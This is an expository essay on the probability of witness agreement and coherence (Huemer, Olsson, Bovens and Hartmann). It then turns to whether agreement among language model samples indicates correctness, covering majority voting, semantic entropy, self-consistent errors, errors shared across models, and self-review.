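In 1997 the American philosopher Michael Huemer proved that agreement has no effect when all four equations hold. His proof assumes that none of the probabilities is 0 or 1, and it uses Bayes' theorem, which for the first report is P(A | E₁) = P(E₁ | A) × P(A) / P(E₁).

1. The report E₁ leaves the probability of A unchanged, so by Bayes' theorem P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁). The witness is no more likely to say that John was there if he was than in general.
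2. P(E₁) is an average of P(E₁ | A) and P(E₁ | not-A), weighted by the probabilities of A and not-A. Since P(E₁ | A) equals the average, P(E₁ | not-A) must equal it too. The same holds for E₂.
3. By conditional independence, P(E₁, E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A), which is P(E₁) × P(E₂). For the same reason, P(E₁, E₂ | not-A) is also P(E₁) × P(E₂).
4. The two reports together are therefore exactly as likely if John was absent as if he was there, and Bayes' theorem gives P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A).

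Suppose twenty witnesses each toss a coin and say "John was there" if it lands heads. It is very improbable that all twenty will say so, and that improbability is what impressed BonJour. But their agreement is equally improbable whether or not John was there, so it is not evidence about whether he was. Agreement, however unlikely, is evidence for a claim only if it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

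Olsson extended the proof to witnesses whose reports differ but support each other, for example that a suspect has a gun and that he is a professional criminal. If neither report has any credibility alone, the pair has none either. But if each has a little credibility and the reports are conditionally independent, the two together support the claim more than either does alone, as Lewis thought.

### Three ways to defend BonJour

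Huemer later decided that his proof had not refuted coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he argues that conditional independence, which was meant to exclude witnesses who copy each other, is a stronger condition than a coherentist needs. Agreement counts as evidence if, once the first witness has reported a claim, the second is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false.

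For example, suppose A, the claim that John was there, has a prior probability of 0.5. If he was not there, each witness independently says yes half the time, so both say yes a quarter of the time. If he was there, the witnesses always give the same answer, and it is yes half the time. A yes from one witness is then no evidence for A, because it is equally likely whether or not John was there. But two yeses are twice as likely if he was there, so they raise the probability of A to two-thirds.

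Two noes also raise the probability of A to two-thirds, which is absurd. Huemer shows that coherentists get this kind of result whenever they combine his weaker condition with the original definition of a report without credibility. He therefore redefines a report with no credibility by itself as one that leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness does *not* make the same report. Under this definition, agreement in asserting A can raise its probability, but agreement in not asserting A no longer does.

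Poston (2021) notes in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* that Huemer's conditions give up both conditional independence and the original idea that the witnesses have no individual credibility. On Huemer's definition, a report that only the first witness makes is equally likely whether A is true or false. If a report that both make is more likely when A is true, then overall the first witness is more likely to report A when it is true. Someone who has heard only that witness should therefore already have raised the probability of A, so the witness has some individual credibility, which is all Lewis asked for. Huemer has shown that a coherentist can avoid contradicting probability theory, though he still does not find coherentism plausible.

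Poston gives up the probabilistic framework and uses ECHO, Thagard's computer model of coherence. In ECHO, a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains and conflicts with its rivals. A simplified version scores each way of accepting some statements and rejecting others by how many of these relations it respects. The hypothesis that a witness is truthful and the rival hypothesis that the witness is misleading both explain a single report, so accepting either one and rejecting the other scores 2. The model therefore favours neither hypothesis for a single report, but it favours the hypothesis of truthfulness when several witnesses who have had no observed contact make the same report, which is the pattern BonJour described.

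Poston takes the tie to mean that one report from a witness of unknown reliability should leave our confidence where it was. That seems wrong, because unknown reliability is different from no reliability. If a stranger has an even chance of being truthful and reports something quite specific that we had thought very improbable, we should think it much more probable than before. BonJour's example is convincing because we imagine witnesses like this stranger, whose reports have some credibility, and not people tossing coins.

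In a third defence, Roche accepts the proof but denies that it is about coherentism. He argues in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* that coherentists deny only that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs. They can allow that a report raises the probability of what the witness reports. A coherentist whose beliefs about eyesight and honesty lead her to trust a witness a little can meet Lewis's condition without any foundations. I think Roche is right about what the proof refutes, and his defence has the advantage of leaving the probability calculations about agreement unchanged.

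### Independent, copied and clustered reports

Suppose A has a probability of 0.5 before any source reports, and each source reports A with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false. A report is then four times as likely if A is true, so each independent report multiplies the odds by four. One report makes the odds 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Two make them 16 to 1, or 0.94, and three make them 64 to 1, or 0.98.

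Agreement among enough weak sources can be as strong evidence as agreement among a few good ones. If each source reports A with probability 0.55 when it is true and 0.45 when it is false, one report raises the probability of A only from 0.50 to 0.55, but twenty independent reports of A raise it to 0.98. The Condorcet jury theorem relies on the same effect. Olsson (2018) states in *Bayesian Epistemology* that if voters are independent and somewhat reliable, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as more voters join.

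Copying changes these figures a great deal. Alvin Goldman has shown that a witness who only repeats what another witness said adds nothing to the probability. But we usually don't know whether anyone copied. Suppose the sources are as reliable as in the first example, but there is a 0.5 chance that they all repeat one original source. The table compares this case with full independence.

| Agreeing reports | Probability of A if the sources are certainly independent | Probability of A with a 0.5 chance of copying | Chance of copying after hearing the reports |
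|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

To get the figure for three reports, we average the cases with and without copying. If A is true, the chance of getting three reports of A is 0.8 with copying and 0.8³, or 0.512, without it, for an average of 0.656. If A is false, the chances are 0.2 and 0.008, for an average of 0.104. The probability of A is then 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.104), or 0.86.

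After three reports the probability begins to fall, even though every new source agrees, because independent sources that are right 80% of the time should sometimes disagree. Ten of them would all report a true claim only about 11% of the time, while ten copies of one source would all report it 80% of the time. Unanimity among ten sources therefore suggests copying, and ten copied reports provide no more evidence than one. As the number of agreeing reports grows, copying becomes nearly certain and the probability of A returns to 0.80, its value after a single report.

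In this example, a dissenter would make the claim *more* probable. If nine sources report A and the tenth does not, the ten cannot all have copied one source, so they must be independent. The dissent cancels one of the nine reports, and the remaining eight make the odds more than 65,000 to 1 in favor of A. Real copying is rarely so perfect, and two dissenters could have copied each other, so that number is only illustrative. But a little disagreement can be good evidence that the sources that agree reached their view separately.

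Sources can also agree on a falsehood without any copying, if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two conditionally independent sources answer a question that has one right answer, and each is right 30% of the time. Both are right with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Both are wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, but they agree on a wrong answer only if they make the same mistake.

If errors spread evenly over 99 wrong answers, the chance that both sources make the same mistake is 0.49 / 99, or about 0.005. An answer they share is then right with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.005), or 0.95. Lewis had this sort of case in mind when he said that a false witness chooses from a very large number of equally possible stories. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong answers, the chance of a shared mistake rises to 0.163, and the probability that a shared answer is right falls to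 0.36. If all errors fall on one wrong answer, two wrong sources always agree, and a shared answer is right with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or 0.16.

The last figure is lower than the 0.30 we would assign after hearing one source, so here agreement is evidence against the answer. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Two strangers can both say so without having copied anyone, and their answers are conditionally independent if, given that the capital is Canberra, one stranger's answer doesn't change the probability of the other's. When errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, agreement raises the probability of an answer only if a source is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. With 30% accuracy, this requires at least three possible wrong answers. Samples from a single language model can share mistakes in the same way, so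 a tester needs to know how the model's errors are distributed as well as how often it is right.

### Measuring coherence

In these examples the sources either say exactly the same thing or they don't. Lewis and BonJour were interested in whole systems of belief, in which the beliefs have different contents and fit together more or less well. We need a measure of fit to find out whether a better fit makes such a system more likely to be true.

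Olsson and, independently, David Glass suggested a measure of coherence in 2002. It is the probability that all the statements in a set are true, divided by the probability that at least one is. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects in a robbery. One witness says that Steve, Martin or David did it, and another says that Steve, John or James did it. Both are right only if Steve did it, which has a probability of 0.1. At least one is right if any of the five named men did it, which has a probability of 0.5. The coherence of the two statements is therefore 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. If both witnesses had said "Steve did it", the coherence would have been 1, the maximum.

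This measure also gives a score of 1 to two witnesses who both say "Steve, Martin or David did it", though their agreement is less striking. In 1999 Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure that gives specific agreement a higher score. Olsson thinks the first measure captures how much the witnesses agree, while Shogenji's captures how striking their agreement is. Philosophers have since proposed many other measures but have not settled on one.

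Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that no measure of coherence could guarantee that a more coherent set of beliefs is more likely to be true. In their example, a detective believes that Dunnit had a motive for murder, that several credible witnesses saw him do it, and that another credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the belief about the twin makes the set more coherent, but it also makes the beliefs less likely to all be true, because the added belief could itself be false.

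This argument leaves out the detective's evidence for the twin. We want to know how probable a set of statements is given that someone has reported or come to believe each of them. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed in 2002 that, when probability is understood this way, a longer and more coherent set can be more probable than the shorter one it extends. This left open Klein and Warfield's question of whether the more coherent set is always more probable when the sources are independent, have some credibility, and are equally reliable in the cases we compare.

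### Two impossibility theorems

A more coherent set of statements is not always more likely to be true, on any reasonable measure of coherence. Bovens and Hartmann (2006) prove this in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* with two sets of three statements. Each statement comes from a separate source, and the sources are independent and equally reliable. The table gives the prior probability that none, one, two or all three of a set's statements are false. The last two columns give the probability that the whole set is true after all three sources have reported.

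| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | Set is true, reliability 0.9 | Set is true, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Set 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Reliability here measures how much less likely a source is to report a statement if it is false than if it is true. At a reliability of 0.9, the source is a tenth as likely to report a false statement as a true one. At 0.5, it is half as likely. We calculate a set's probability after the reports from four terms. The first is the prior probability that all three statements are true. The others are the prior probability that one is false multiplied by this fraction, that two are false multiplied by its square, and that all three are false multiplied by its cube. For Set 2 at a reliability of 0.9, the terms are 0.05, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.00005. The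 set's probability is the first term divided by the sum of all four, which is 0.65.

Both sets were equally likely to be true beforehand, but which is more probable afterwards depends on how reliable the sources are. Good sources rarely make two mistakes at once, so the main risk is that exactly one statement is false. Set 2 ends up more probable in this case because it was less likely to have exactly one false statement. With poor sources, two mistakes are quite possible, and Set 2 ends up less probable because it had a 0.70 chance of having two false statements.

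A coherence measure depends only on the statements and their probabilities, so its ranking of the two sets can't change with the reliability of the sources. Ranking Set 1 as more coherent gives the wrong order when reliability is 0.9, and ranking Set 2 as more coherent gives the wrong order when it is 0.5. Bovens and Hartmann's argument therefore works against every measure that ranks one of these sets above the other.

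Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, objects that a measure could still escape by giving both sets the same score. His own theorem uses the simplest possible case, two independent witnesses who both assert a claim H. Each witness is either completely reliable, with probability *r*, or completely unreliable. An unreliable witness asserts H with a probability equal to its prior probability, *h*, whether or not it is true. After both witnesses have asserted H, its probability is:

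(*h* + *r*(1 − *h*))² / (*h* + *r*²(1 − *h*))

As *h* rises from 0 to 1, this quantity falls until *h* = *r* / (1 + *r*) and then rises. It is high when *h* is very small because, as Lewis argued, two unreliable witnesses would rarely make the same improbable claim, so witnesses who do are probably reliable. It is high when *h* is large because H was already probable.

Olsson's proof works because the value of *h* at the lowest point changes with *r*. It is close to 0 when *r* is close to 0, and approaches 1/2 as *r* approaches 1. Since both witnesses say the same thing, a coherence measure can depend only on *h*. Suppose it gives different scores to *h* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.3. If it rates agreement on the less probable claim as more coherent, we set *r* to 0.05. Agreement then gives that claim a probability of only 0.21 and the other claim 0.37. If it rates agreement on the more probable claim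 as more coherent, we set *r* to 0.6, which gives the less probable claim 0.97 and the other 0.94. In both cases, the more coherent reports are less likely to be true.

The same method works for any two values of *h* below one half, and a further step covers the other values. A measure can avoid the counterexamples only by giving every such case the same score, but then the score doesn't indicate how probable the claim is. The Olsson–Glass measure avoids them because it always gives perfect agreement a score of 1, but it fails in other cases. If two people say that a die came up one, their coherence is perfect. If 99 people say so and another says that it was one or two, coherence falls to 0.5, even though we should be more confident than in the first case that the die came up one.

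### What the theorems leave standing

The theorems show that coherence doesn't guarantee higher probability even in favourable conditions. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that we should stop expecting to rank every pair of sets by coherence. Symptoms that all point to one disease are clearly more coherent than symptoms that rarely occur together. For sets with more complicated relations among their members, such as those in the table, there may be no fact about which is more coherent.

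Huemer questions the assumption that coherence depends only on what the reports say. If one witness asserts a claim twice, the contents are the same as when two witnesses assert it once each, but only the second case is coherent in the sense that interests a coherentist. He adds that a fair comparison should also hold fixed the prior probability of each separate statement, and the proofs fail under that condition. This demand may be reasonable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the more we hold fixed, the easier it is for coherence to track probability, until the connection becomes true by definition.

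Staffan Angere accepts the theorems and asks how often the exceptions occur. He used computer simulations to compare sets of statements under several measures of coherence. For almost all the measures that philosophers take seriously, the more coherent set was the more probable one in most cases. *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification* (2007) concludes that coherence is a fallible indication of probability. *Coherence as a heuristic* (2008) found that the measures do about equally well when we know very little, and that their performance differs more as we learn more. Angere's reply seems to me the most useful, because it explains why people who rely on coherence are usually not making a mistake. How often coherence indicates probability in practice will depend on whether real cases resemble the simulated ones, and cases where sources share a misconception may not.

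According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roche has also proved the weaker result that assuming a set of statements is coherent raises the probability of each one. The increase may be very small, and the encyclopedia warns that the result shouldn't give coherentists much comfort.

A lack of coherence may be more useful than coherence, because it can give people a reason to look for an error, even if it doesn't show what the error is. In 2011 a team of physicists in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, with statistical evidence well above the usual standard for a discovery. Most physicists suspected an error because the result conflicted with the theory of relativity, and investigators later found a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

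Trpin and Justin discuss this case in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* and use a simulation to test when such suspicion helps. Their simulated investigators knew which events in a small world affected which others, for example that clouds affect the chance of rain, but had to learn the probabilities from observations. Some used every observation, and others rejected evidence that would have made their beliefs less coherent. When much of the evidence contained random errors, rejecting the evidence that reduced coherence made beliefs more accurate. When there were few errors, or when the errors were all in the same direction, it led the investigators away from the truth.

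Their example of the second kind is the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan published a slightly wrong value in 1913 because he used the wrong viscosity for air. Later experiments often gave more accurate values, but physicists tended to dismiss these as outliers because they disagreed with Millikan's, and it took decades for the accepted value to become correct. Each laboratory did its own experiment, but the values physicists kept were not independent of his.

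## Fifty answers from one model: agreement compared with correctness

Agreement among dozens of samples from one language model is good evidence that an answer is correct only if the model's mistakes are scattered across different answers. The samples aren't copied from one another, but they come from the same model, so its mistakes may cluster on one wrong answer, as people's mistakes about the capital of Australia cluster on Sydney.

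### Majority voting

The simplest way to use agreement among samples is to take a vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method for questions that need several steps of reasoning. The researchers used chain-of-thought prompting, which means showing the model a few worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. The usual practice had been to take one answer at temperature 0. Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples and returned the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning.

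On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% and that of a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. The gains on commonsense questions were smaller. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the benefit.

One problem asked how far apart a cyclist's two stops are on a 60-mile trip, if the first is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. PaLM's single answer was 40, because it did not subtract the last 15 miles. One sample subtracted both distances from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, so both got 25. Wang and colleagues thought that voting works because a hard problem often has several correct routes to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

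The right answer wins the vote if it appears in more samples than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are diverse. Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to select the answer the model gives most often, even when that answer is wrong.

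Voting can raise accuracy even when agreement is a poor guide to which answers are right. Suppose a model is asked ten questions. On seven of them, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other three, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 80% of the time. A single sample is right 48% of the time on average. A vote among many samples gets the first seven questions right and the last three wrong, which raises accuracy to 70%. But the winning answer has 60% agreement on the questions the vote gets right and 80% on those it gets wrong, so someone who trusted only the answers with the most agreement would keep only the three wrong ones.

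On GSM8K, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that answers with more agreement were more often correct. They suggested that low agreement could show when a model "doesn't know". Developers have since used agreement as a confidence score, for example to decide which answers to accept without review and which questions to pass to a more expensive model.

### Ding's audit

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether agreement among a model's answers indicates correctness on difficult questions. Fifty-three students in a graduate computer science course each drew 50 samples at temperature 1 for every question assigned to them, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.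 The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano.

Each of the 5,300 entries consisted of one student's 50 samples from one model on one question. For each entry, Ding calculated the self-consistency and checked whether the majority answer matched the answer key. He then measured how closely the two were related using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 if entries that rank higher on one tend to rank neither higher nor lower on the other, and 1 if the rankings are identical.

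The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (at most 0.38), as one would expect, because wrong answers can scatter across a thousand possible numbers on AIME but only three options on GPQA.

The GPQA results show how little high agreement could mean:

| Model and prompt | Average self-consistency | Majority answer correct | Entries with self-consistency of at least 0.8 | Share of those that were wrong |
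|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than mini. In 77% of its entries, at least 40 of the 50 samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Overall, 52% of its majority answers were wrong, so accepting only the high-agreement answers would have reduced the error rate by just four percentage points. For mini with chain of thought, the same rule would have reduced it from 42% to 28%.

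Calibration was also worst for GPT-4.1. Ding grouped entries by their level of agreement and compared that level with each group's share of correct answers. The average gap was 41 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 22 for mini with chain of thought. He suggests that training after the initial text-prediction stage may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but he did not test this.

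Many of the confident errors recurred when another student asked the same question. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 got samples that had high agreement and were mostly wrong. Usually only two or three students had tried a given question, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds, but it shows that many of these errors were not accidents of one run or one student's prompt.

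Part of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, put the options in two new random orders and drew 50 samples per question in each order. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although with so few questions the drops are uncertain. Mini's majority answer was the same option, whatever its letter, in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models also chose the letter D too rarely, whichever option it labelled. When all 50 samples use the same order, any effect of that order is common to all of them. A tester can remove this source of agreement by reshuffling the options before each sample.

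Agreement was still useful. A rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed needed 60% fewer samples on average and made no more errors than using all 50. The alternatives were not clearly better measures of confidence. On 50 GPQA questions, agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the confidence mini stated in words and 0.19 for the probability it assigned to its own answer being true. The sets of questions were too small to rank the three methods.

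These models are old, and the students didn't record which versions they used, so in May 2026 Ding reran part of the comparison on versions of GPT-4.1 and mini dated April 2025. With 20 samples on each of 48 questions, both models got 48% right, and GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more, scoring 0.89 compared with 0.82 for mini. The main study also left out models trained to reason at length before they answer, which most leading models now do.

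In a smaller check with similar results, Ding tested three newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, on 48 GPQA questions, drawing ten samples per question from each. Opus, the largest, reached a self-consistency of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Sonnet was wrong on 20% of its answers at that level. Opus got 58% of all the questions right and Sonnet 63%, a difference of about two questions. The check supports the claim that high agreement can accompany many errors in these models too, but it can't establish that the largest model is generally the worst. Anthropic has since replaced all three models.

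### A fixed preference for one wrong answer

High agreement on a wrong answer could arise in two ways. The model might have a stable preference for that answer, so that independent samples often give it. Or the samples in a run might agree more than such a preference would produce, for example because that run's prompt shifted them all toward the same answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses Ding's data to estimate how much of the agreement the first explanation accounts for.

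For each run with a wrong majority, the researchers counted how often the model gave each answer in other runs on the same question. They then simulated independent samples with those proportions, kept the simulated runs in which the majority was wrong, and compared their level of agreement with that of the real run. For example, if the simulated runs showed 80% agreement and the real samples agreed completely, the model's preference for certain answers would account for four-fifths of the observed agreement.

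A fixed preference accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers in GPQA and 59% to 78% in AIME. Zhang and colleagues also tested five models from the Qwen and Gemma families, whose weights anyone can download. For these they used a single prompt and drew 32 samples in each of four runs. In all ten combinations of model and benchmark, the fixed preference accounted for essentially all the agreement.

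The difference may have arisen because the students wrote their own prompts, and a model's most common wrong answer can change with the prompt. A simulation that let this answer vary from run to run produced more than enough agreement to make up for what was missing on AIME. But the open-weights models differed from GPT-4.1 in both origin and sampling procedure, so we can't tell from the study which of the two mattered.

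The open-weights result is unsurprising, because with a fixed prompt only the random draw changes between samples. Fifty samples identify the model's most common answer much more reliably than five do, but they add hardly any evidence that this answer is right.

Fifty answers from one model may not even show which answer the model would favour under another prompt. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of GPT-4.1 mini's runs on the same question, the majority answer differed in 40% of the pairs on GPQA and 82% on AIME. Even when at least 98% of the answers in a GPQA run agreed, the other run had a different majority answer 17% of the time.

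### Detecting errors by disagreement

Disagreement between samples, like any other contradiction, is a more dependable signal than agreement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding "confabulations", its term for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, in that another random sample might produce a different answer.

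Counting distinct answers is harder when the model writes sentences. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are three strings with one meaning. The method groups two answers together if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a second language model judges whether they do. It then measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of samples in each group, the simplest version of semantic entropy is:

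SE = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or 0.90. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum for ten samples, 2.30. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean Canberra, even if they are worded differently, and it is also 0 if all ten mean Sydney, which is wrong.

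Researchers usually report how well such a detector works as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, counting a tie as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

For example, take three right answers with semantic entropies of 0, 0 and 0.9, and two wrong answers with 0.6 and 1.3. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Suppose instead that the model had repeated each wrong answer in every sample, so that both had an entropy of 0. Each would tie with two of the right answers and score lower than the third. Ties count as half, so the AUROC would be 2/6, or 0.33, which is worse than chance. Entropy can't fall below 0, so an error the model repeats every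 time can never score higher than a right answer.

Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79. A version that ignored meaning and measured only the variation in wording had 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues stated that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data. Their tests included both consistent and inconsistent errors, so the average does not show how much the method's performance differs between the two.

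Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took each question that a model answered wrongly at temperature 0 and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. If all 15 meant the same as the first answer, they counted the error as self-consistent. A temperature of 0.5 favours the most likely tokens, so some of these errors would probably have varied at temperature 1.

Across four models and two sets of trivia and science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Asking the model whether its own answer was true did somewhat better on self-consistent errors, with 0.53 to 0.75. Probes, which use a model's internal activations, did better still when Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same question set. The probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors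 and 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied.

Tan and colleagues compared models ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 series and from 1 billion to 70 billion in the Llama 3 series. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. These models date from 2024, and the trend may not hold for every later generation. Where it does hold, checking for disagreement between samples works best on the kind of error that larger models make much less often.

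### Asking a second model

A model that repeats its mistakes may still disagree with another model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They therefore had a second model read the first model's answer and trained another probe on the second model's internal numbers. Combining the two probes improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test. For Llama 3.1-8B on science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

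The second model may have helped mostly because it contained more knowledge, rather than because it was different from the first. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, from the same series, reached 0.869. A probe on Llama 3.1-70B, from a different series, did hardly any better, at 0.874. Second models with only 3 billion parameters helped less, whichever series they came from.

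Other evidence suggests that models share many mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues cite the rate as 60%. More accurate models shared more errors, as did models with a common origin. Two versions of Llama gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Some pairs with no publicly known connection also gave matching wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one collection, and they chose the same wrong answer on almost all of them.

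The figures of 9.6% and 60% measure different things. Tan and colleagues started from all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the second model answered correctly. Kim and colleagues considered only questions both models got wrong. If the second model answered correctly 70% of the questions the first model got wrong, and made the same mistake on 60% of the rest, the overlap would be 18%. Multiple-choice questions also make shared mistakes more likely than free text does.

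The value of a second model's opinion depends heavily on how often it repeats the first model's errors. Suppose that 80% of the first model's consistent answers are right and that the second model agrees with 90% of the right ones. If it also repeats 9.6% of the wrong ones, an answer that both models give is right 97% of the time. If it repeats 60% of the wrong ones, the figure is 86%. The second case would arise only if the second model failed on every question the first one failed on, so real cases will usually fall between the two.

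Ding found some overlap between the wrong answers of GPT-4.1 and the Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance given how often each model picked each letter. The result for Sonnet was similar. Opus chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 6 of the 12 questions both got wrong, which could be a coincidence.

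Larger panels don't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of that gap may come from the weaker models on the panel. But at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, and there was no way to tell from the vote which one it was.

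### Models that accept their own work

Consistency can also mean that a model applies an idea the same way when it writes something and when it later checks what it wrote. This matters when one model does both, as when a coding assistant reviews its own changes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured this kind of consistency in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

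Mancoridis and Hitzig ran nearly 4,000 tests of twelve kinds, covering 491 concepts. These tests need no answer key. In one kind, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, and then has to solve the new question. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch and listed its attributes, but when it checked its work, it answered that the line did not have all of them. They adjusted the scores so that 0 meant agreement no better than chance and 1 meant perfect agreement.

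They then took a collection of doctor-confirmed mistakes that models had made on realistic medical cases, and recorded how often each model reproduced them for each medical concept. Models with higher consistency scores reproduced *more* of them. Among models with equal accuracy on a standard medical exam, a consistency score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

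This is a comparison between models. Within a single model, the concepts it applied more consistently were no more prone to mistakes than the others, so the result is no reason to distrust a particular answer just because the model endorsed it. Ten models are also very few for such a comparison. Because the study was observational and the models differ in many ways besides consistency, it can't show that consistency causes mistakes.

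The association became considerably weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out a test in which the model gives a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then judges its own work. They point to a similar failure in the medical cases, where a model gives roughly the right advice but omits a warning or the signs that should send a patient to hospital. They also acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect a tendency to say yes. A model that approves whatever it reads would look consistent on many of the tests but would review its own medical advice poorly.

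### The case for consistency as "almost" correctness

Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) take a more favourable view in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, a survey of methods that have a model evaluate and revise its own answers. They call this view the "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness" hypothesis. They argue that most training data is correct, partly because developers clean it. The model learns this data only as probabilities, so its answers vary. Making the model more consistent strengthens whatever it learned best, true or false, and since most of that is true, accuracy should improve overall.

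The gains from majority voting and the twelve positive correlations in Ding's audit support this hypothesis. Liang and colleagues limit the hypothesis to questions within the range of what the model has learned. They think many of the experiments in which models failed to improve their own answers used puzzles outside that range, or questions that nobody could answer without outside information. GPQA was difficult enough for GPT-4.1 that it may also fall partly outside that range.

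But the hypothesis concerns the average effect of making a model more consistent, and doesn't imply that a particular consistent answer is probably right. In the ten-question example, voting improves accuracy from 48% to 70%, as Liang and colleagues would predict, even though the answers with the most agreement are all wrong. Mostly correct training text also does little for a question on which the text is mostly wrong. As a model learns the rest, such questions account for a growing share of its remaining mistakes. "Almost" is therefore reasonable for easy and familiar material, but risky for the difficult questions on which people most want a measure of confidence.

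### Answers that have to be right every time

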